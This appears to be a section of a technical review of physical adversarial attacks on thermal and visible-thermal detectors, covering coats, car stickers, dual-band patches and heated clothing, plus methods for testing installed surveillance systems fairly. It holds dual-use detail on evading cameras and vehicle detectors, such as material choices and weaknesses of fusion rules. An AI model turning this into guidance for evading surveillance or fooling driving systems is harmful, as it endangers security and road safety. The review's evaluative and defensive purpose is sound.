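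The renderer is differentiable, so the program can calculate how moving a square slightly would change each pixel and therefore the detector's score. This requires full access to the detector. The detector was YOLOv9, released in 2024 and much newer than the YOLOv3 used in earlier thermal work.

The three-dimensional model handles viewing angle much better than pose or folds. The figure always stands with its arms hanging. Random changes shift each square by at most half a centimetre and rotate it by less than two degrees, much less than cloth moves when someone sits down or reaches for a door.

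### From simulation to film

Eight volunteers wore the coat, a second coat with the same 36 squares in random places, and ordinary clothes. They turned on the spot at 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed thermal camera. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, 2,000 for each outfit. The table gives the share of people whom YOLOv9 missed.

| Garment | Simulation | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors |
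|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares in random places | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares in computed places | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The computed coat lost 6 points between simulation and the indoor films, and nearly 10 outdoors. The random coat lost more, so the computed coat's advantage grew slightly, from 48 points in simulation to 54 on film, but the bulb board's pattern had lost part of its advantage on film.

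With the wearer 5 metres away, the success rate stayed above 77% at all 11 angles around the body. It was higher from the front and back than from the sides, where there are fewer squares. With the wearer facing the camera, it stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. Each rate comes from 100 similar images, so small differences between angles mean little. The drop beyond 8 metres matters more, because many security and vehicle cameras have to detect people much farther away.

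All the filmed results use a confidence threshold of 0.7, which is high. Zhu and colleagues justify it partly by citing 0.75 as typical in the original YOLOv9 paper. They may have confused two settings, since YOLO papers normally use 0.75 as a threshold for the overlap between two boxes, and common YOLO software has a default confidence threshold of 0.25. In simulation, the computed pattern performed much better than the random one at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, but the 80% result would not hold for a camera with a lower threshold.

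The coat's effectiveness also depended heavily on the detector its pattern was computed for. In simulation, the pattern computed for YOLOv9 hid 50% to 58% of people from three other YOLO versions, 40% to 43% from two relatives of Faster R-CNN and only 26% to 31% from four transformer detectors. Random squares hid 38.19% of people from YOLOv9, so the pattern may add nothing against the transformer detectors, but the paper gives no random control for them.

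A second pattern, computed against YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR together, raised the simulated rates for the same nine detectors to between 70% and 81%. In filmed tests, the published rates for six of them range from 57% to 68%. Each of these detectors is closely related to one of the three used to compute the pattern, though the researchers call them unseen. A product with a different design could therefore be more resistant.

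### Heat, weather and movement

Covering more of the body doesn't always help. In simulation, six squares hid 22.38% of people, 36 hid 86.38% and 60 hid 83.73%. Enlarging the squares beyond a certain size also made them slightly less effective. This agrees with the weak result for fully insulated clothing in 2022, because a body covered in one even shade loses its internal contrast but keeps its shape.

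The coat's 36 squares cover about 0.13 square metres, roughly 7% of an adult's skin, so most of the wearer's heat can escape and the coat is easier to wear. Cooling or insulating the whole body would be far more uncomfortable and, judging by the 2022 controls, less effective against a detector.

Hot weather weakens the pattern, as the insulation formula given earlier predicts, and the researchers say it no longer shows clearly above 30 °C. The formula also implies that heavy winter clothing would weaken it. With skin at 33 °C and air at 0 °C, a square with twice the heat resistance of a thin coat would look about 8 °C colder than the coat around it. Under a winter coat with four times the thin coat's resistance, the difference would be about 2 °C. The volunteers wore a thin sun-protection coat, so the results don't apply to heavy clothing.

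Zhu and colleagues also filmed in sunny, cloudy and foggy weather, where the success rates were 78.08%, 75.83% and 74.58%. The rates on a city road, a hillside and a riverside were similar. But the paper doesn't report the rates for control garments in these conditions, or the air temperatures, which probably matter more than cloud or fog at such short distances. After five hours of wear, the coat's success rate fell from 83.17% to 77.83%, meaning the detector missed the wearer in 32 fewer of the 600 images taken at each time.

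Posture had a larger effect:

| Arms | Standing | Sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 81.06% | 77.51% |
| Lifted | 76.85% | 75.30% |
| Spread | 73.22% | 71.98% |
| Crossed | 60.79% | 56.19% |

Crossed arms cover the squares on the chest, and a bag or another pedestrian in front of the wearer could too. According to the paper, heavy occlusion weakens the attack. In the main test people turned on the spot, so the test gives no separate figure for walking, which swings the arms across the coat and shifts the cloth.

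Even a person missed in 80% of frames still appears in one frame out of five. If frames were independent, a system that raised an alarm after a single detection would find the wearer within ten frames with a probability of

$$1-0.8011^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

Frames in a video aren't independent, so the true probability is likely lower, and a count of missed frames isn't enough to calculate it. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue for reporting whether an attack persists over time. A system that reduces false alarms by requiring several detections in a row would be easier to evade.

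Passers-by are less likely to notice the 2026 coat than the 2022 clothing, which *Thermal Topology Collapse* rates as conspicuous. Zhu and colleagues state that the coat looks ordinary but report no test with observers. The squares inside the coat probably show up in infrared because they cool its outer surface, although Zhu and colleagues say that infrared penetrates the cloth. The T-shirt in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) looks plain black until heating brings out a pattern, which takes up to 50 seconds. Clothing that also targets colour cameras, such as that in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), needs a visible pattern, so it can't look plain while it works.

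### Why cars differ from people

The 2026 paper presents its attack as the first infrared attack based on three-dimensional modelling, but its lead author had already used the approach on vehicles two years earlier. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to hide a full-size car from a thermal detector at every viewing angle, including from above.

Temperature varies much more across a car than across a person. The bonnet over a running engine is far hotter than the doors, the sun warms the roof and whichever side faces it, and the pattern changes after the engine stops. Earlier thermal attacks on vehicles used model cars without engines and worked only within about 30 degrees of one direction. But a car has rigid, fairly flat panels that don't fold or change pose, so a digital model can match a real car more closely than it can match a clothed person.

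The stickers are thin metal film, which lowers the surface's emissivity rather than its temperature. The researchers give an emissivity of about 0.1 for the film and 0.8 for the car's surface. They attribute the 0.8 to steel, but it more likely comes from the paint, since bare metal reflects most heat. If a bonnet is at 60 °C and reflects surroundings at 10 °C, a thermal camera would show the paint at about 50 °C and the film at about 15 °C.

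The group made the digital car from thermal photographs of a Mercedes A-Class with its engine running, a model that one of the researchers owned. The program designed five dark shapes for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. It didn't draw each outline directly. It adjusted a three-dimensional form and used the form's shadow as the shape of the sticker, because this allows more possible outlines than earlier methods, which forbid shapes that split or cross themselves. It minimised

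$$L=f_{obj}+\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i L_i,$$

where the four terms $L_i$ penalise jagged or irregular forms and the $w_i$ are their weights. The detector was Faster R-CNN, and the program had full access to it.

The results below are the shares of cars that the detector missed at a threshold of 0.6.

| Test | Computed stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.31% | 18.26% | 2.10% |
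| Model cars, 1:24 scale, warmed | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |
| Full-size cars, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Full-size cars, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

The controls make this one of the strongest results in the thermal literature. On full-size cars, random shapes of the same film barely affected the detector, so almost all of the effect came from the computed shapes. The detector missed 19.08% of the model cars even without stickers, so they were a poor substitute for full-size cars.

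The 3,688 images of full-size cars have limited variety because they come from 30 videos of two cars of the same model, one black and one white. The videos were filmed in car parks above and below ground on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The camera stood 1 to 2 metres high, so the images barely show the roofs from above. The evidence for steep angles comes from the simulation and the model cars on a turntable.

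The simulated distances ran only from 1 to 8 metres. A car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so a driving system has to detect the car ahead from much farther away. The researchers did not test the stickers from a moving vehicle.

In simulation, the same stickers hid the car from six other detectors in 73.35% to 95.80% of pictures. These percentages don't account for misses in the control tests. YOLOv3 missed 86.52% of cars with the computed stickers, but it also missed 50.00% with random stickers and 25.15% with none. Against YOLOv3, the computed shapes added 37 points over random ones, compared with 78 against Faster R-CNN.

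The high success rate an hour after the engine stopped doesn't show that the stickers work on a cold car, because an engine takes longer than that to cool completely and the day was sunny. In an underground car park, a car left overnight cools to about the temperature of the walls around it, so the pattern disappears. Outdoors at night, film that reflects a clear sky would still look colder than the paint.

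Metal film on a painted door is also visible, unlike insulation inside a coat, although a passer-by may take it for decoration. The 2024 study still appears to be the only published civilian test of a thermal attack on full-size cars, so nobody seems to have measured how well the stickers work against newer detectors in video, on other car models or after weeks of dirt and rain.

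## Systems that combine visible and thermal cameras

Zhu and colleagues designed the insulating coat and the car stickers to fool only thermal cameras. An ordinary camera next to the thermal one would still show a person in a coat, or a car with odd shapes on its doors. A system that uses both cameras should therefore be harder to fool, because one object has to change both the light and the heat that they record. Since 2023 several groups have tried to make such an object. They report success rates of 50% to 90%, but most of these figures don't show that both cameras were fooled at the same moment.

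### How a detector combines two pictures

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* sorts detectors that use both visible and thermal images into four designs. In early fusion, the software joins the two images before a single network processes them. In mid-fusion, each image passes through its own layers before the network merges the results. In late fusion, two networks each produce boxes and scores, which the software merges. The fourth design runs two independent detectors side by side.

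With independent detectors, much depends on the rule that combines their answers. Let $c_v$ be the confidence of the visible detector, $c_t$ that of the thermal detector and $\tau$ the threshold. If either detector can raise the alarm, the attacker needs

$$\max(c_v,c_t)<\tau.$$

If both detectors have to agree before the alarm sounds, the attacker only needs to push one score below $\tau$. Suppose a printed patch lowers $c_v$ from 0.9 to 0.2, $c_t$ stays at 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5. A system that needs only one detection still finds the person, but a system that needs both does not. A late-fusion system that averages the scores gets 0.55 and only just finds the person. Requiring agreement to reduce false alarms therefore makes the system easier to fool than either camera alone.

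Under the first rule, if two separate attacks each work in 70% of frames and their failures are unrelated, both will work together in 49% of frames. The failures are usually related, though, as when a wearer turns away from the cameras and spoils both patterns at once. This overlap brings the joint rate closer to 70%.

Mid-fusion has another requirement. The network merges information from the same position in both pictures, so a car has to appear in the same place in each. But the two lenses sit side by side and see the scene from slightly different points. If they are a distance $b$ apart and the software has aligned their pictures for objects at distance $Z_0$, an object at distance $Z$ appears displaced by

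$$s=F\,b\left(\frac1Z-\frac1{Z_0}\right)$$

pixels, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. For the 384-pixel thermal camera in the earlier example, $F$ is about 464. With lenses 10 centimetres apart and pictures aligned at 10 metres, a person at 5 metres is off by nearly 5 pixels. Many recent fused detectors contain a step that corrects such shifts.

### One shape for both cameras

In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) based their attack on shape because both visible and thermal cameras record it. Their patches are pieces of white insulation, which appear as a white shape on the clothes in an ordinary camera's image and as a cool shape with the same outline in a thermal image. They believed this was the first physical attack on both bands at once, but the 2026 clothing paper describes a design called AdvB as the first.

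The search moves points around the outline of each patch and joins them with a smooth curve. It needs only the detectors' scores and measures progress in each band as

$$D=\frac{c-c'}{c-\tau},$$

where $c$ is the detector's confidence without the patches and $c'$ its confidence with them. $D$ reaches 1 when the detector is about to miss the person. The program then tries to raise the smaller of the two values. Suppose both detectors start at 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5. One pair of patches lowers the visible score to 0.5 and the thermal score to 0.8, so the values of $D$ are 1 and 0.25. Another pair lowers both scores to 0.66, which gives 0.6 twice. Adding the values favours the first pair, which leaves the thermal detector almost untouched, while the smaller value favours the second. In simulation, adding the values hid 50.83% of people from both detectors and using the smaller value hid 73.33%.

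The attack targeted two separate copies of YOLOv3, one for visible images and one for infrared, and succeeded only if both missed the person. The 73.33% success rate comes from 120 pictures, with a new pair of patches computed for each. Circles, squares, rectangles and triangles of the same size in the same places hid the person from both detectors in about 5% of cases, so the patches' shape clearly mattered. The journal version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), also let the program move the patches around the body, which raised the rate to 83.33%.

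For the physical test, Wei and colleagues filmed a person for 20 seconds in each setting, or about 200 frames. By default, the person stood indoors, 4 metres from the cameras and facing them.

| Setting | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Default | 73.5% |
| 6 metres away | 71.0% |
| 15 degrees to the side | 67.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |
| 30 degrees to the side | 46.5% |

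These are true joint rates, which makes them more useful than many of the higher figures that followed. But each comes from one short clip at a high confidence threshold of 0.7, and there was no filmed control with ordinary clothing or plain shapes. The paper also doesn't give separate physical results for each band, so it's unclear whether the visible or the thermal camera detected the person outdoors.

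*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) computes a printed poster for the visible detector and a cold patch for the thermal one separately, rather than using one shape for both. The cold patch is then attached to the back of the poster.

### Colours that heat up in the sun

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses one printed board to make both the visible and the thermal pattern. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones and become warmer, so a coloured pattern also appears in the thermal image. The researchers photographed printed colour samples with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict the thermal grey level of each colour. The attack program can then adjust the colours based on their effect on both images.

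They explain the heating with the formula

$$T=\left(\frac{\alpha G}{\varepsilon\sigma}+T_{air}^4\right)^{1/4},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, $G$ the strength of the sunlight, $\varepsilon$ the emissivity and $\sigma$ the physical constant from the grey-body relation. They put $\alpha$ at about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. With sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.95, black comes out at 106 °C and white at 46 °C. That is far too hot for a board outdoors, because the formula leaves out cooling by the air. A rough rule that includes it is

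$$T-T_{air}\approx\frac{\alpha G}{h},$$

with $h$ around 20 watts per square metre and degree in light wind. Black then reaches 56 °C and white 28 °C. Under thick cloud, at 100 watts per square metre, the difference between them shrinks from 28 °C to 3.5 °C, and wind that doubles $h$ halves it again. Long and colleagues argue that the pattern stays visible because there is sunlight in cloudy weather too. That is true, but their colour network learned its grey levels under one stable kind of lighting.

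In simulated tests against YOLOv5 on four datasets, the attack did best on LLVIP, where it hid 73.1% of targets. This result has no physical counterpart, because LLVIP consists of low-light street scenes and the simulation pasted in a sun-warmed texture that the sun couldn't have warmed there.

The physical test used a board 1.2 metres square on a car roof, filmed from drones. Long and colleagues report that three patches worked from all sides at distances of about 10 to 90 or 100 metres, as long as the car was turned by no more than 50 or 60 degrees. They don't report the number of flights or frames, or the share of frames in which the patches worked. Plain boards in five colours hid cars in at most 10.9% of cases, compared with more than 70% for the computed pattern. This is a good control, but they don't report the number of trials for it either.

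### Materials that look alike and radiate differently

MEC-Patch relies on differences in emissivity instead of sunlight, so its pattern should also work at night. Huang and colleagues divide a round patch into rings and sectors like a dartboard, and an evolutionary search fills each cell with one of 26 industrial materials. Each material's colour affects the visible image, and its emissivity affects the thermal image. The search looks for small patches that fool the detector and match the colours of their background.

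The best pairs of materials have the same colour and very different emissivities. In the list, thinly anodised red aluminium has an emissivity of 0.25 and red ceramic about 0.85. On a surface at 30 °C that reflects surroundings at 10 °C, their apparent temperatures would differ by about 12 °C. A black with low emissivity is harder to find, because the thicker coatings that darken the metal also make it radiate better. The list has black aluminium at 0.55 and deep black aluminium at 0.82. Huang and colleagues describe a coating that darkens polished aluminium while its emissivity stays at 0.15, but their list has no material that is both that dark and that low in emissivity.

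They tested the patches against four YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN. On DroneVehicle, a dataset of paired visible and thermal images taken by drones, the success rates ranged from 64.1% to 81.7%. In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes they ranged from 53.5% to 59.0%, while random patches succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases. The computed patches covered up to 30% of a vehicle's bounding box and were much less effective when they covered only 10%.

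No one has published a physical test of these patches, so there are no distances to report. Huang and colleagues apparently copied the rates for the three older methods from the CDUPatch paper, since the figures match to the last decimal wherever the detectors overlap. Part of MEC-Patch's lead over those methods could therefore come from differences in how the two groups trained their detectors.

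### A T-shirt with a switch

A later paper, *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses one source of heat to change both the visible and the thermal image. The black T-shirt from the previous section has an outer layer of dye that turns transparent at around 30 °C, with a printed pattern beneath it and heating pads beneath the pattern. When the pads warm up, the thermal camera records their shape and the ordinary camera records the print.

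In the main example, a thermal detector found the wearer with a confidence of 0.84 and a visible detector with 0.85. Once the shirt had warmed up, both confidences fell below 0.4. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5, so both detectors missed the wearer in the same scene. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 might still have reported the wearer.

The researchers filmed in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. They state a success rate above 80% but give no table, number of wearers or number of frames to support it. In their simulations, the pad shapes hid 85.4% of people in LLVIP from a thermal YOLOv3, but the printed pattern hid only 54.4% of people in a standard collection of pedestrian photographs from a visible YOLOv3. The two detectors can't both miss more people than the visible one misses alone, so a joint rate above 80% seems unlikely unless the filmed scenes were much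 easier for the attacker.

Both detectors missed the wearer at distances up to 30 metres and angles within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, only the thermal detector still missed the wearer, because the print was too small and blurred to work on the visible one.

Warm weather could also activate the shirt without the pads. In the earlier clothing example, the outer surface is halfway between skin and air temperature, so with skin at 33 °C it reaches 30 °C when the air is at 27 °C. A black shirt in the sun would reach 30 °C at a lower air temperature. The print would then be visible to passers-by, and pads set to 30 °C would no longer stand out to a thermal camera.

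### Making the two pictures disagree

The attacks so far change how a target looks. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Xiaopei Zhu's) describes CamoShift, an attack that also changes where the target appears in one of the two images. It targets the way fused detectors match positions between the images. The tests used two fusion networks, C2Former and COMO, both designed to correct small shifts between the cameras.

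The attacker's program first designs a visible patch that resembles an ordinary surface, such as rust or dried mud, and predicts its thermal appearance with a colour network like the one in CDUPatch. It then erases the vehicle from the thermal picture, fills the gap with plausible background and pastes the vehicle back up to 12, 24 or 48 pixels away in each direction, depending on the vehicle's size. The detection network now merges a vehicle in the visible picture with empty road in the thermal one, and finds heat where the visible picture shows no vehicle.

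A network might simply report the car in its new place, so Zhu and colleagues count a success only if there is no box at either position. This stricter rule lowered the success rate against YOLOv8 on DroneVehicle from 93.7% to 78.4%. Under the same rule, the success rate against COMO ranged from 57.3% to 65.8% across four datasets. On DroneVehicle, COMO's average precision (AP), averaged over vehicle types, fell from 88.14% to 21.81%.

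All of this was done in software, without physical trials or distances. No patch can move a car's heat to another part of the road, and Zhu and colleagues say the shift represents the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at different moments. At 10 metres, where each pixel of the example camera covers 2 centimetres, a car crossing the view at 50 km/h moves 12 pixels in about 17 milliseconds. Unsynchronised cameras could easily be that far apart in time. However, the attacker doesn't control the timing, and there is no shift when the car is parked.

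The experiment therefore shows more about fused detectors than about attackers. In the step-by-step results, a camouflaged patch without the shift hid 44.2% of vehicles from COMO, and adding the shift raised this to 60.2%. The paper doesn't report results for the shift alone on an unpatched car, which would show installers how badly a poorly synchronised pair of cameras performs with no attacker present.

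### Did both bands fail at once?

Long and colleagues describe the targets of CDUPatch as detectors for both bands, but they report attack success rates for each band separately and describe no step that merges the two. On their own drone pictures, the overall rate for YOLOv5 is 71.5%, exactly the average of the rates for the two bands, 69.2% and 73.8%. The overall rate for YOLOv8 is also the average of its two single-band rates. The overall rates therefore appear to have been calculated by averaging the two bands, and a system in which either camera can raise the alarm would catch more vehicles than they imply.

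The joint rate has limits that follow from the separate ones. If an attack hides a share $a$ of the vehicles in one band and a share $b$ in the other, and both detectors could find all of them beforehand, then the share $J$ hidden in both satisfies

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(a,b).$$

| Attack and detector | Hidden from visible | Hidden from thermal | Possible range for both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
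| CDUPatch, YOLOv5 | 69.2% | 73.8% | 43.0% to 69.2% |
| CDUPatch, YOLOv8 | 63.0% | 67.4% | 30.4% to 63.0% |
| MEC-Patch, YOLOv5 | 64.2% | 76.8% | 41.0% to 64.2% |
| MEC-Patch, YOLOv11 | 61.0% | 78.4% | 39.4% to 61.0% |

MEC-Patch's overall rates for YOLOv5 on the three main collections are 72.0%, 77.7% and 86.1%, all above 64.2%, the highest joint rate consistent with the table. Huang and colleagues don't say which pictures they used for the table, so a different test set might explain the gap. If it doesn't, their overall rates can't be joint rates either.

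### When two bands were safer than one

The step-by-step results for CamoShift give the clearest measurement of what fusion adds, because they show how much worse an attack does when it ignores the thermal camera. A patch without the colour network, which apparently altered only the visible picture, hid 32.3% of vehicles from COMO. Adding a matching pattern to the thermal picture raised the rate to 53.1%.

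But 32.3% is high for an attack that did not alter the thermal picture. A separate thermal detector should have found most of the vehicles. COMO lost some of the benefit of the unaltered thermal picture by merging the two pictures inside the network, where bad information from one can spoil good information from the other. Independent detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, avoid this problem, but their false alarms add up.

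Fused detectors also didn't consistently do better than simpler software. Zhu and colleagues reran CDUPatch on four collections, with each pattern computed on COMO.

| Collection | YOLOv8 | C2Former | COMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 51.6% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| M3FD | 46.8% | 47.0% | 44.4% |
| LLVIP | 18.1% | 31.3% | 24.3% |
| VEDAI | 49.3% | 26.3% | 49.8% |

YOLOv8 served as a baseline without the special components that COMO and C2Former use to combine the bands. Its results hardly differed from COMO's, even on the datasets where it did slightly better, and COMO was at a disadvantage because the patterns were computed on it. C2Former did clearly better than YOLOv8 on one dataset and clearly worse on another. The rerun also casts doubt on the original figures, since CDUPatch hid 63.0% of targets in LLVIP from YOLOv8 in its own paper and 18.1% here. Some of the drop is probably because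 the pattern came from a different network this time.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* tested the same kind of clothing on all four designs, in simulation and in filmed tests, and reports that it could attack every one. The clothing's pattern was computed to work against several designs at once, so keeping the fusion method secret may protect a system less than its owner expects.

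The second camera also helps only when it records useful information. On a dark street the visible picture is nearly empty, so a system with two cameras is little better than a thermal camera alone. On a warm afternoon, when people and pavement have similar temperatures, the system relies mostly on the visible camera. An attacker can choose a time when only one camera is useful and prepare an attack for that camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore warn that testing only in visible light can overstate or understate the risk. They also suggest treating disagreement between the cameras as a warning sign.

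Some designers have the fused network estimate the quality of each picture. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) found that a detector trained on clean pictures loses accuracy under simulated sensor faults, by an amount that depends on the fault. Its remedy estimates the type and severity of the fault in each band and gives more weight to the better picture. This should help in fog or with a noisy sensor, but it may not help against an adversarial patch, because the picture around the patch is sharp and properly exposed, and the network may rate it as reliable.

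## Running a fair test and reading published success rates

Most of the success rates so far come from cameras that researchers chose and software they trained themselves, so these rates are weak evidence of how a particular installed system behaves. The system's owner can find out by testing it, but the test has to separate the effect of the attack from everything else that makes software miss people or misread signs.

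### Decide which failure matters

For most systems, the failure is a missed alarm, a wrong identity or a misread sign or number plate. Before filming, the tester should write down which failure matters and what counts as one trial, such as one walk across a yard, one approach to a gate or one drive past a sign. At a gate, the tester should count "no face found", "unknown person" and "wrong name" separately because the gate responds differently to each.

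Testers who skip this step tend to count missed frames because that is easy. The mistake becomes clear when the share of missed frames rises but the alarm log stays the same.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks, which work in visible light, on four car models from 2023 and 2024. The three models that read speed limits displayed a new limit only as the car passed the sign, which is where the limit starts to apply. A tester who checked the dashboard on the approach would have recorded a miss every time, even for an unaltered sign. The researchers therefore counted an attack as successful only if the sign was missing from the display when the driver needed it.

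### Record what happens without an attack

Detectors miss people even when no one is attacking them. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) maps one detector's confidence in a pedestrian at 72 positions, combining three camera heights, three distances and eight angles. Without any adversarial object, the average confidence was above 0.8 in some positions and below 0.6 in others. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector would miss some people because of the camera's position alone.

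If $m_0$ is the share of people missed without the attack and $m_a$ the share missed with it, the attack's own effect is roughly

$$s=\frac{m_a-m_0}{1-m_0}.$$

A system that misses 20% of people normally and 60% under attack has lost half of the people it would otherwise have found. This calculation assumes that the attack never makes anyone easier to detect. Without a baseline, a tester would report the attack's success rate as 60%. A clue to this error is that the misses cluster at the same steep angles and long distances whichever attack the tester tries.

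### Include a control object

The control should match the attack in everything except the computed pattern. For lamps on glasses, the control is the same glasses with the lamps off. For ink or insulating squares, it is the same amount of material in random places. Without a control, the effect of covering the body is mistaken for an effect of the pattern, as the blank board showed for the bulb patch. A test without controls may still hint at this problem if every pattern works about equally well.

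The order of filming matters too. If the control runs take place at noon and the attack runs at dusk, the result includes the effect of changes in light and temperature. Zhu, Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their 2026 tests of the insulating coat by having the same volunteers wear all three garments at the same positions. Alternating the garments within a session deals with the remaining changes in light and temperature.

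### Vary distance, angle, light and temperature

A fair test uses the positions where the system has to work. If the fence is 25 metres from the camera, results at 5 metres are of little use. Testing at a single position can badly mislead, as with the cold lines that hid people far more often at 5 metres than at 2. The sign of this error is a high, steady success rate that drops sharply when somebody moves the camera.

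An overall average can hide the same problem. Suppose an attack works in 90 of 100 images at 5 metres and in 2 of 20 images at 25 metres. The overall rate is 77%, but the average of the rates at the two distances is 50%, and the rate at 25 metres is only 10%. A report should therefore give the rate and the number of trials for each position.

A camera that changes mode at night needs a full set of runs in each mode. For thermal cameras, the tester should record the air temperature and how long the wearer has been outside. For tests in daylight, the tester should record the light level. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested on sunny afternoons at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, more than four times the brightest light in which Zimmer and colleagues measured their infrared shadows on signs.

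### Use the installed camera and its settings

A camera adjusts gain, reduces noise, sharpens edges and compresses the video before the detector receives it. Any of these steps can weaken a pattern or, occasionally, strengthen it. The test should therefore use the video that the installed software receives, with the current software version and its usual thresholds. A handheld camera and a downloaded detector are a different system, and the baseline shows this when they detect plainly dressed people much more or less often than the installed system does.

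Testers should separately check how the detector's confidence threshold affects the results. In tests of the insulating coat, the share of people missed rose with the threshold for every garment, including ordinary clothes. A miss rate therefore means little without the threshold and the number of false alarms at that setting. Many products don't show confidence scores, which leaves the tester with only the alarm log or the display.

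### Repeat with other people on other days

An attack that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, because an attack that works 63% of the time fails three times in a row in about one case in twenty. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to 10%.

Extra frames from the same video add much less information. If $n$ frames come from videos with $m$ frames each, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within one video are (from 0 to 1), the frames are worth about

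$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues had 2,000 images of each garment, or about 60 per video. If $\rho$ were 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, those images would be worth about 107 independent ones, and the margin of error on an 80% success rate would be about 8 points instead of 2. The coat's lead of 54 points over randomly placed squares easily survives that correction. A lead of 5 points would not.

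A tester who counts each frame as a separate trial gets very narrow margins of error, and the next session's results fall far outside them. Calculating one success rate per person per day first shows how much the results really vary.

### Safety and consent

Someone qualified in optical safety should calculate the exposure before anyone switches on an infrared lamp or laser. The calculation has to cover the nearest point where anyone could stand, including guards and passers-by, because the exposure estimates for the lamp cap were high and people can't see the light. Heated clothing needs limits on temperature and wearing time.

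Volunteers should give written consent after hearing what light or heat they will be exposed to, what the cameras record and how long the tester will keep the footage. They must be free to stop at any time. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so face tests need particular care. Tsinghua University's ethics committee approved the coat experiments.

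The test site also needs to be safe. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park with no other vehicles or people, and told the manufacturer about the attacks that worked. While a building's alarm is under test, the building needs another form of protection, and the people who answer the alarm need to know the schedule.

### From missed frames to missed alarms

As the calculation for the insulating coat showed, a system can still find someone whom it misses in most frames. If it misses 90% of frames and the person is in view for 30 independent frames, about one second of video, the probability of at least one detection is

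$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 96\%.$$

If the 30 frames were so alike that they counted as only five independent frames, it would be 41%. The rule for raising the alarm matters just as much.

| Alarm sounds after | Frames independent | All 30 frames give the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detection | 96% | 10% |
| Any three detections | 59% | 10% |
| Three detections in a row | 2.5% | 10% |

The same 90% can therefore mean that the alarm almost always sounds or that it almost never does. To find out which, testers have to run the whole system and record whether the alarm sounds each time.

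Trackers also complicate the calculation. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined trackers of the kind used in driving software. With recommended settings at 30 frames per second, the tracker starts following an object after six frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without a detection. To erase an object that the tracker already follows, an attack therefore has to work in 60 consecutive frames. If frames were independent, even an attack that works in 98% of them would succeed 60 times in a row only about 30% of the time.

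That protection doesn't extend to someone the tracker has never picked up. A person who walks into view already wearing the attack only has to avoid being detected six times in a row. A test should therefore include people who enter from outside the picture and people who start in plain view and then activate the attack. Dela Cruz and colleagues think on-demand activation should be tested separately, because a system that looks stable while the clothing is switched off may fail once the wearer turns it on.

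A low miss rate does not prove that tracking is safe either. Jia and colleagues also moved a detected box slightly to one side instead of erasing it, which pulled the track away from the real object. In simulations on 20 driving videos, the attack needed an average of two to three altered frames. The tester should therefore check whether the system keeps the same identity number on the same person.

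Some cars remember signs for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later and kept it until they drove past its position. If a sign is in view for $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to memorise it, and an attack works in a share $x$ of them, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m.$$

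With $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, hiding a real sign works 3% of the time and planting a fake one works 97% of the time. A fuller version of the first formula, applied to measurements of three printed hiding attacks, reduced their average success rates from 47.5–87.1% to 5.2–45.1%. Infrared attacks that change a reading fall between the two cases, since one good frame might fix the right reading in memory and one bad frame might fix the wrong one. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

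### Why published rates can't be ranked

The table compares what five published rates count.

| Attack | Reported rate | One trial | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps on a cap | Over 70% | One attacker's photograph paired with a similar victim's, in simulation | Photographs of 3 attackers |
| Laser glasses | 60% | One victim, after 15 attackers had each tried 190 settings | 15 |
| Ink on the face | 82.46% | One frame of a 35-second video | Not reported |
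| Cold patches (*Thermal Topology Collapse*) | 92.59% | One image of a wearer, possibly after some exclusions | Not reported |
| Insulating coat | 80.11% | One person in one image | 8 |

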